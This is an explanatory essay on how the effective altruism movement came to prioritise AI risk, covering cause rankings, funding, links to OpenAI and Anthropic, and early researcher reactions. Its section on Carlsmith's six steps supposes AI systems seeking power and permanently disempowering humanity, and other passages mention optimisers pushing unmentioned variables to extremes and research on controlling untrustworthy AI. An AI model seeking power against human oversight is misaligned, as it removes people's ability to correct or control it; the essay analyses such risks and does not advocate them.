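The comparison undervalues the nets a little, because they mostly save small children with nearly their whole lives ahead of them. Counting years of life instead of lives would narrow the gap, but by far less than the factor of 500 between the two guesses.

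This sum doesn't include future people, so nobody has to be a longtermist to accept it, though many who accept it are. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the report on the movement's 2024 survey, Pedersen and Moss (2025), *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, and asked why anyone would call AI risk a longtermist cause. One reply was that respondents who gave AI a high priority also gave nearly twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. This is weak evidence that they are longtermists, because the option they chose was labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and a person worried only about the next decade would put AI there too. The survey's finding that people who rank AI highly tend to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most is better evidence.

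In *Technical and Philosophical Questions Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, Open Philanthropy calls its way of comparing opportunities across causes very intuitive and heuristic.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt from within the movement to quantify the risk. In a long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

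| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
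| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Dividing the argument into steps lets critics say exactly where they disagree, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead in either direction. Yudkowsky calls the downward error the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100 per cent, so the product shrinks as the list gets longer. They also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened. A world that had already suffered enormous damage from power-seeking AI would be very strange, and the probability of the next step in that world may be very different from what it seems now.

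The estimate could just as easily be too high. People may give a middling percentage when they have no idea, and six such guesses still multiply to a number that sounds alarming. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities should be a quarter lower, the true answer is below 1 per cent. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own figures, which ranged from far below one in a thousand to more than three in four. The exercise helped people see where they disagreed but did little to settle those disagreements.

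### Objections from inside the movement and nearby

Karnofsky had objected in 2012 to Pascal's Mugging, in which a huge stake makes up for a minute probability, and in 2016 he had to explain why he wasn't falling for it himself. He answered that a probability is suspect when someone has made it up and simply has no reason to go lower. His own, he said, came from an investigation, and he would have given a lower number if his advisers had listed more unsolved problems. He pointed out that he had given lower numbers to other predictions, such as 5 per cent or less for meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

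This is a good defence of the 10 per cent, but it doesn't cover the other probability in the argument, the chance that a particular grant makes the difference. In the examples above, that chance is five in a million at best. Supporters reply that people vote on similar odds, and nobody considers voting a case of Pascal's mugging. But voters can estimate their odds from past elections, while donors to AI safety have no comparable record because human extinction has never happened.

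Many members share the discomfort. The 2022 *EA Survey*, by Elsey and Moss, found that 66 per cent of respondents were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact. The expected-value sum assumes risk neutrality, but only 37 per cent endorsed being roughly risk-neutral even if this raised the odds of having no impact at all, and 41 per cent rejected it.

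David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the movement's reasoning about existential risk, found a problem in the longtermist version of the case. Suppose that every century humanity survives is equally valuable, and that the risk of extinction is the same in each. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the expected future is worth four centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is only 1 per cent, removing it for this century raises the expected value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century either way. In general, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* the risk, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds exactly *f* × *v*. People who think that the danger is great and permanent can't claim astronomical benefits from reducing it now, because on their view something else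 will probably kill humanity soon afterwards.

The usual reply is that the risk will fall. On this view humanity is in a "time of perils", and if it survives the next century or two it will be safe for a very long time, perhaps because a well-aligned superintelligence will protect it. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect this. He is right that the astronomical figures depend on such a premise and that people often leave it out, but the illustrative calculation for people now alive doesn't depend on it.

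Another worry is cluelessness, which the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves has set out in detail. The distant consequences of an act may be far larger than the foreseeable ones, and if we can't tell whether they are good or bad, it's hard to say that the act does good. In AI, for example, effective altruists helped to start the leading labs so that people who understood the dangers would control the technology, but according to The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times, they probably sped it up by adding to the competition.

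Bed nets have unforeseeable effects too, since every child who survives changes the following centuries. Cluelessness about these effects therefore doesn't by itself favour poverty over AI. But a donor who sets aside effects on the distant future can still find out whether the nets reduced malaria deaths, while a donor to safety research may never learn whether it helped. Karnofsky partly anticipated this problem by preferring work that would be useful in many futures, above all increasing the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks.

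The simplest objection is that money and talent spent on AI can't be used to help the poor or animals. If saving a life costs $5,000, each $10 million that goes to safety research could have saved about 2,000 people. Defenders answer that the movement funds several causes at once, and that global health still gets more money than AI. Open Philanthropy has deliberately divided its giving among different moral outlooks so that no single line of reasoning determines where all the money goes. The surveys also give little sign that AI has crowded out animal welfare, which has risen in members' ratings along with AI. But AI may be drawing recruits away from other causes. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observed that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities. A student who joins an AI safety group may never hear the case for bed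 nets.

### How the rankings moved

Whatever the founders had believed at the start, many members moved towards long-term causes after joining. In the movement's first survey, in 2015, global poverty and health ranked clearly ahead of all other causes. By 2019, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty, and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

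The membership as a whole has not put AI clearly above global health. Ratings of AI had risen steadily since the first survey, but AI and global poverty were close to level in 2022 and tied for first in 2024. Pedersen and Moss report that 35 per cent of the 2024 respondents called AI a top priority and 30 per cent said the same of global health, while about 70 per cent put each at or near the top. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that respondents asked to divide the movement's resources gave 36.6 per cent to causes that help people in the near term and 35 per cent to longtermist ones.

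The most involved members favour longtermist causes more strongly than others do. Those who described themselves as highly engaged in 2024 gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to helping people in the near term, while the less engaged gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. In the 2022 data, Elsey and Moss found that 47 per cent of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause, against 13 per cent who gave it only to a near-term human one. When the movement's leaders described their ideal division of resources in 2019, they assigned a larger share to AI and other existential risks, and a smaller one to global health, than ordinary members did in a survey about four years later.

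Engagement predicts these answers better than age or sex does, but the surveys don't show why. People may become convinced as they learn more, or those who find the AI arguments silly may stop taking part. The second process would make the most engaged members look increasingly convinced even if nobody changed their mind. Because people choose whether to fill in the survey, the totals probably also give too much weight to the views of the most engaged.

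80,000 Hours had for years ranked AI at or near the top of its list of pressing problems. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, and said it thought AGI might arrive by 2030. It kept its older advice on other problems available, but most new material would be about AI.

In October 2025 MacAskill proposed that effective altruism keep its existing causes and add neglected questions about a world with AGI, such as whether AI systems can suffer, who would govern space, and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. Some people he knew in AI safety regarded effective altruism as a legacy movement that could fade away, while others wanted it to return to poverty and animals. He thought that about 15 per cent of members might work on the new questions for now, and 30 per cent or more later. Neglectedness had earlier been a reason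 to work on technical safety, but he now used it to argue for other work. A new safety researcher could by then earn around $1 million a year at some employers, counting equity, so the field no longer depended on altruists to fill its jobs. He also saw a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI would not arrive within ten years, and he wanted the movement to still make sense in that case.

Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the movement's New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that he had at first been sceptical of the turn to AI but now thought he had been "totally wrong about it". In the same report, which the Khaleej Times carried that November, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism acknowledged that AI safety was getting the most emphasis but insisted that the movement was about more than AI.

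## What money and people did the movement bring to AI safety and to the AI companies?

The first large gift for research on AI risk came from Elon Musk, who was not part of the movement. In January 2015, just after the Puerto Rico conference that helped change Karnofsky's mind, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Galef (2015) announced the gift in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. The institute invited proposals and chose 37 projects, with some extra money from Open Philanthropy. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, and $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. The field was so small that this second grant, worth about £1 million, would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on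 smarter-than-human AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

### From thousands to a billion

Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research and some difficulty judging its quality. In 2017 it added $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 totalled about $336 million, or 12 per cent of its giving, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, which relies on an analysis posted on LessWrong.

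Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026, covering technical research, security and efforts to build up the field. In August 2026 alone the funder committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025. It had not planned on this increase. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

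Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly because its staff increasingly think that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be big enough by then to use the money well. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation in which Geoffrey Irving leads research on alignment. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, got more than $70 million for two years. Most grants now need the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million for a new institute 12 days after his first conversation with the funder.

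Other funders are much smaller, as estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* show. Many of them are guesses from public information.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
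| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

The first figure is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because it counts a different set of grants. With the smaller funders included, the totals are roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Not all of the money comes from the movement. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

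Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had argued with Karnofsky about tripwires in 2011, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It began in 2019 and made 89 grants in 2025. Tallinn wants to restrict AI more than most donors do, and his priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely data centres. That is more than 700 times the philanthropic funding estimated above. The comparison is rough, since some of those data centres do other work and the AI companies also employ safety researchers. Still, the gap is too large for the movement to have outspent the industry. Its money mattered because hardly anyone else was paying for AI safety work.

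### What FTX gave and took away

For most of 2022 the movement seemed to have a second funder on the scale of Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened that February and said it would give away at least $100 million within the year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a longtermist philosopher previously at Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill advised it. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other longtermist causes.

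The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some people who had already left jobs or hired staff suddenly had no funding. FTX's creditors then tried to recover what it had paid out. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million.

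Moskovitz's fortune had also shrunk that year as Meta's share price fell, and Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much it could afford, so the movement lost one large donor while the other was cutting back. The damage to its reputation lasted longer. AFP's report in the Khaleej Times describes steady growth until 2022 and then several difficult years, and the Centre's Zachary Robinson said only in late 2026 that "We're on an up right now".

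### The researchers

By a rough count, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, about 300 of them on technical research. By September 2025 the number had grown to about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

These figures mostly leave out academics and company researchers who do similar work under another name, so the true number is probably higher. They also include people who were not influenced by effective altruism. The count of 500 includes staff at the European Union's AI Office, and at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are better known for work on the present harms of AI. The movement clearly helped the field grow, but nobody knows what share of the 1,100 it recruited.

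Training programmes are the clearest example of recruitment. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months of full-time work. It began as a side project of people connected with a student initiative at Stanford, funded by a $250,000 grant made in 2019, according to Coefficient Giving's letter. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. It admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security, some of them at the large AI companies.

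That last figure includes an unknown number of people who would have found such jobs anyway, since anyone who competes for a place at those odds is already determined. A fair test would compare people who got a place with applicants who only just missed one.

Similar programmes have multiplied, and organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish one in 2026, about twice the number of people in the whole field a year earlier. The field lacks senior people to supervise them, as well as experienced managers and operations staff. Only a few dozen people worldwide work on choosing AI safety grants, so each has a lot of influence over which ideas are considered.

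### DeepMind and OpenAI

The ties to companies are older than most of the grants. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and took the risk seriously. In 2010 he and Hassabis spoke at a conference that the Singularity Institute had helped to start. They met Peter Thiel there, and he became one of their first large investors. Tallinn invested too, partly so that someone worried about safety would have a voice in the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the early investors lost whatever control they had.

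In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky got a seat on the board. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected the benefits to come mainly from the partnership, and less from anything the money paid for. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, argue for alignment research and help to oversee safety and governance.

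Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It was right to disclose these ties, but the decision still wasn't independent, because the people best placed to advise Open Philanthropy on OpenAI's importance worked at OpenAI.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI more than it wanted the money. Still, the grant made up nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI received. Its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but the company later put the donations it had received at about $130 million.

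Defenders of the grant say that without it, OpenAI would have raised money elsewhere and probably turned to commercial investors sooner. The effect of the board seat is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference, but it has not published a detailed answer, apparently in part because of confidentiality.

### The board crisis of November 2023

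Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found a competitor. By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

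On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and they didn't mention any danger from AI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

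Many commentators immediately blamed effective altruism for Altman's removal. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which was also a major funder of her centre at Georgetown, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain. But removing Altman required four votes, and the other two came from Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom was known as a member of the movement.

Later evidence suggests that the dispute was about trust. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, or that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said that he had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, and had tried to push her out after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. In 2025 Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written the outside directors a long memo accusing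 Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

This was partly connected to safety, because directors who think a technology could be catastrophic will care more than most about a chief executive who misinforms them. Sutskever also testified that the board talked to Anthropic during the crisis about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, though Toner disputed his account of her role. No public evidence shows that an effective altruist organisation planned or directed the dismissal. How much the directors' private fears about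 AI influenced them is still unknown. Open Philanthropy's 2017 idea that outsiders on the board could steer a leading lab proved much weaker once the staff and the main investor opposed the board.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, largely over how to develop powerful AI safely. Most of their first investors belonged to the movement or had close ties to it. Tallinn led the first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. In April 2022 Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million, of which about $500 million came from FTX. That was roughly three times what his Future Fund committed to all its causes. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay its customers. Google and Amazon provided most of Anthropic's subsequent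 capital, so the movement's money mattered mainly in the first two years.

Anthropic's leaders now keep their distance. Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, and in 2025 Daniela Amodei called the term outdated and said that she did not identify with it. Critics point to evidence such as the following:

- Dario Amodei signed Giving What We Can's pledge in 2010, as a graduate student, and is number 43 on its register. The Greek news site Madata, in *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* (2026), relays a Wall Street Journal count of at least 50 current and former employees, executives and investors who have signed it.
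- Ben Mann, another co-founder, wrote a blog post in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Karnofsky now works at the company.
- Nearly 30 employees, three of them recruiters, registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.
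- In 2023 Anthropic named five trustees to a body that helps to choose its directors. One was Zachary Robinson, who then ran the American arm of Effective Ventures. Another was Jason Matheny, who had shown Toby Ord how to compare charities.

The movement and Anthropic are closely connected, and a newcomer who read only the denials would underestimate this. The connection does not show that the movement controls the company. Someone's pledge to give away a tenth of their income is little evidence of how fast they think Anthropic should train its next model. The denials may also be partly sincere, since people do leave movements, though after FTX there was an obvious business reason for them.

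### Did the movement speed up the race?

The most serious charge against this activity is that people who feared a race to build superintelligence helped start that race. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly to keep Google, which had bought DeepMind, from controlling the technology. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they did not trust its direction. Each new lab was supposed to be safer than the last, but each also added a competitor. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, but as a co-founder he was in a position to know what had influenced that decision.

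The technical work these people did supports the charge more strongly than the connections between them do. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3, and several of Anthropic's other founders worked on it. Some of them also wrote the 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as they grow, which gave companies a reason to pay for enormous ones. Christiano and Amodei had earlier helped develop a way of training systems on people's ratings of their behaviour, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used this method to help make ChatGPT from a program that continued text.

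Even without effective altruism, somebody would very probably have tried training much larger models. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and published it in 2017. Google and Meta had large AI laboratories of their own, and Nvidia's chips were getting faster for reasons unrelated to the movement. Effective altruism may have led to larger models sooner, but how much sooner is a guess. Its influence must have been greatest before about 2020, when a few people and a few million dollars could still determine whether a lab got started. After ChatGPT, companies had enough incentive to build larger models without the movement.

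Supporters of the labs reply that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it should be someone who worries about it. As an example of restraint, they can point to Anthropic, which says it had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and held it back for fear of setting off a race. Anthropic gave up a possible lead by waiting, but the race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

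The reply also depends on safer companies influencing the others. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. If the companies keep these promises, this will be a good example of one competitor raising another's standards. But a company must keep building leading models to have that influence, which puts pressure on the others. Tallinn, who had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, later publicly doubted that investing was a good way to steer the labs, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest systems.

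On the available evidence, the movement seems to have had more effect on who leads the AI race than on whether there is one, but it still bears some responsibility for the race's speed. No one can settle the question, because we can't observe what would have happened without these labs.

### Who gets the money

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026) argues that the movement's spending is a bigger problem than its principles, because the money increasingly supports a small, privileged subculture around the technology industry. It counts roughly $840 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

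The count is incomplete, since Coefficient Giving says it directed more than $1 billion that year. GiveWell also moves hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health, much of it from other donors. But if the proportions are even roughly right, the movement's largest funder now gives far more to AI than to global health, although health received more for many years, as Robinson points out.

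Jacobin adds that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. It argues that the field can hardly be neglected when Anthropic has just gone public at around $1.5 trillion. This confuses money for AI with money for making it safe, because investors are paying for expected profits and only a small part of Anthropic's spending goes on the problem that the grants address. Jacobin's complaint about tractability is stronger. It says that nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI. Coefficient Giving says that better models have made safety experiments easier, but it doesn't claim to have a single theory of how to make AI go well. Useful experiments may be getting easier to run while there is still no solution in sight.

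Critics also call AI safety insular. New fields normally fund their own members, but AI safety differs in how much it depends on one funder and a small social circle. Coefficient Giving supports the training programmes, many of the organisations that hire their graduates, and some of the journalism about them, including Transformer. Its chief executive discloses that his wife works at MATS. Jacobin also reports that Manifund, a grants platform, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. None of this proves that the research is bad, but it makes independent review more important just as the funder has sped up its approvals.

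The sharpest conflict of interest involves Anthropic's shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake of up to 0.8 per cent of the company into a non-profit in early 2025. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, the stake could have been worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit, but the non-profit's stake still gains value when Anthropic does. The writer Kevin Bass alleges that this wealth supports METR, a non-profit that evaluates Anthropic's models, and explains METR's favourable reviews. Protos did not check his claims. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

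Such conflicts will grow if Anthropic's staff give as much as they have promised. All seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth. When investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer put those pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. The stock-market listing has since raised the figure. Madata reports that The Economist estimated a tenth of three co-founders' wealth at about $6 billion. If the other four own similar stakes, all seven pledges are worth about $110 billion in total.

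Many safety groups could soon depend on people who made their fortunes from a company that those groups are supposed to scrutinise, though these donors may give to other causes, and their shares could fall before they sell them. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, reasoned that if much more money is coming, a dollar given now is worth more than one given later. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving also expected more press attention, and advised organisations to start investing in "high-integrity conduct" before the money arrives.

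## How did machine-learning researchers respond before 2022?

Most machine-learning researchers said nothing in public about superintelligence until reporters began to ask them about it. In 2014, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and comments by the physicist Stephen Hawking and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, brought the subject into the newspapers. The field was having its best years in decades. A deep neural network had won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were competing to hire people who could build such networks. Reporters were now asking these researchers whether their work might kill everyone, and several were annoyed that the question came from people outside their field.

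### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known answer. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. He said a Martian colony might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, with people dying there, but nobody today could do anything useful about it. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. He was questioning the problem's tractability, which had also been Karnofsky's biggest reservation.

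Ng's evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was right that machines learned inefficiently, but translation programs got much better within two years anyway, so inefficient learning was a poor guide to how far away capable systems were. Stuart Russell later made a different comparison, likening AI research to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

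Ng kept using the line. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to committees on killer robots but didn't want to sit on one. He later told an audience at Stanford that hype about evil AI covered up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. If researchers were "spectacularly lucky", he wrote, AI would have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. He thought people had mistaken real progress in one part of AI for progress towards a mind. A deep network could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but it had no representation of cats as more like dogs than like salamanders,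 and it couldn't explain how it reached its answers. The Roomba could clean a room after someone had moved the furniture, but it had no representation of people. Faster chips alone wouldn't close the gap, he argued. Humans had flown for over a century before engineers got a winged machine to land on a branch, and that took new mathematics as well as computing power.

Brooks also cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than amateurs, and both tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. He took this to mean that nobody knows. That is as good a reason to distrust his own estimate of centuries as it is to distrust predictions that superintelligence would arrive soon. In an interview with Econlib (2018), he discussed Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the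 long run. The second half of the law also gives reason to doubt his estimate.

His list of things that deep learning couldn't do has aged badly, since chatbots can now discuss cats and salamanders. His claims about robots have held up better. In November 2026 the latest report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study still listed AI with a physical body among the field's grand challenges, according to Robohub.

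Ng and Brooks argued mainly against "evil" or "malevolent" machines, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on malice. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, came closer to the real disagreement. In Piatetsky (2014), *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, he called intelligent machines "clearly a matter of time", but he rejected the assumption that they would also be autonomous. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reports that he saw the confusion of intelligence with autonomy as a main source of the panic, though he also thought people had misinterpreted Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who polled his colleagues about superintelligence in 2016, raised the same objection in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015).

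LeCun's objection doesn't depend on any forecast. If he is right, a system could be far more intelligent than people and still have no desires, and it would be safe when it arrived. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, which LeCun and Russell debated publicly in 2019.

### Fear of another winter

Older researchers had another reason to dislike the headlines. The field had lost most of its funding twice, in the 1970s and around 1990, in slumps known as AI winters. The reference article *AI winter* describes a chain reaction in which researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, funders cut their budgets and serious research stops. At the field's American conference in 1984, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had lived through the first slump, warned colleagues about a second, which came within a few years.

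Talk of superintelligence could hurt AI research in two ways. It might raise expectations that nobody could meet, and disappointed funders would leave, as they had in earlier AI winters after broken promises. Or it might frighten the public and politicians into restricting research, which had no precedent in the field. Etzioni thought one-sided coverage was already damaging the field's reputation. Neither the loss of funders nor the restrictions happened, and AI attracted a lot of money throughout the years of alarm.

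### Russell and Legg

Stuart Russell was the first leading researcher in the field to take up the worry as a cause. In April 2014 he published an article with Hawking and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They asked readers to imagine a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that this was more or less how people were treating AI.

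That November Russell gave his technical argument in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short piece for the website Edge. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. If someone tells a planner to minimise travel time and doesn't mention pedestrians, nothing in its objective makes it slow down for them. A weak optimiser does little damage this way because it can't find the extreme plans. Russell's worry was therefore about competence at making decisions, not about consciousness, which Ng had told his interviewer AI wasn't on a path to.

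The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is a fair warning against confident claims that something is centuries away, though experts who rightly dismissed an idea tend to be forgotten.

In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding idea was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let a human switch it off, because the human's decision is evidence of what the human wants.

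Shane Legg of DeepMind had been worried for longer. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2028. But he had moved in the Singularity Institute's circles for years, so his agreement was less independent than Russell's. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

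### The middle position

Some of the field's senior figures wanted neither to dismiss the subject nor to make it a priority. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009, when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Few people outside the field noticed the panel, which was sceptical about an intelligence explosion but thought more research would be valuable.

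By January 2015 Tom Dietterich was the association's president, and the press was covering the subject widely. During the association's annual meeting, he and Horvitz responded in a blog post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), and that October they published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of what computational complexity allows. Many problems in learning and planning get harder so quickly as they grow that a much better computer can solve only slightly larger ones, so runaway growth might stall. This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion but a weak one to superintelligence, because human brains face the same limits and nobody has shown that brains come close to them. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that AI systems that design themselves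 might still make large jumps in ability.

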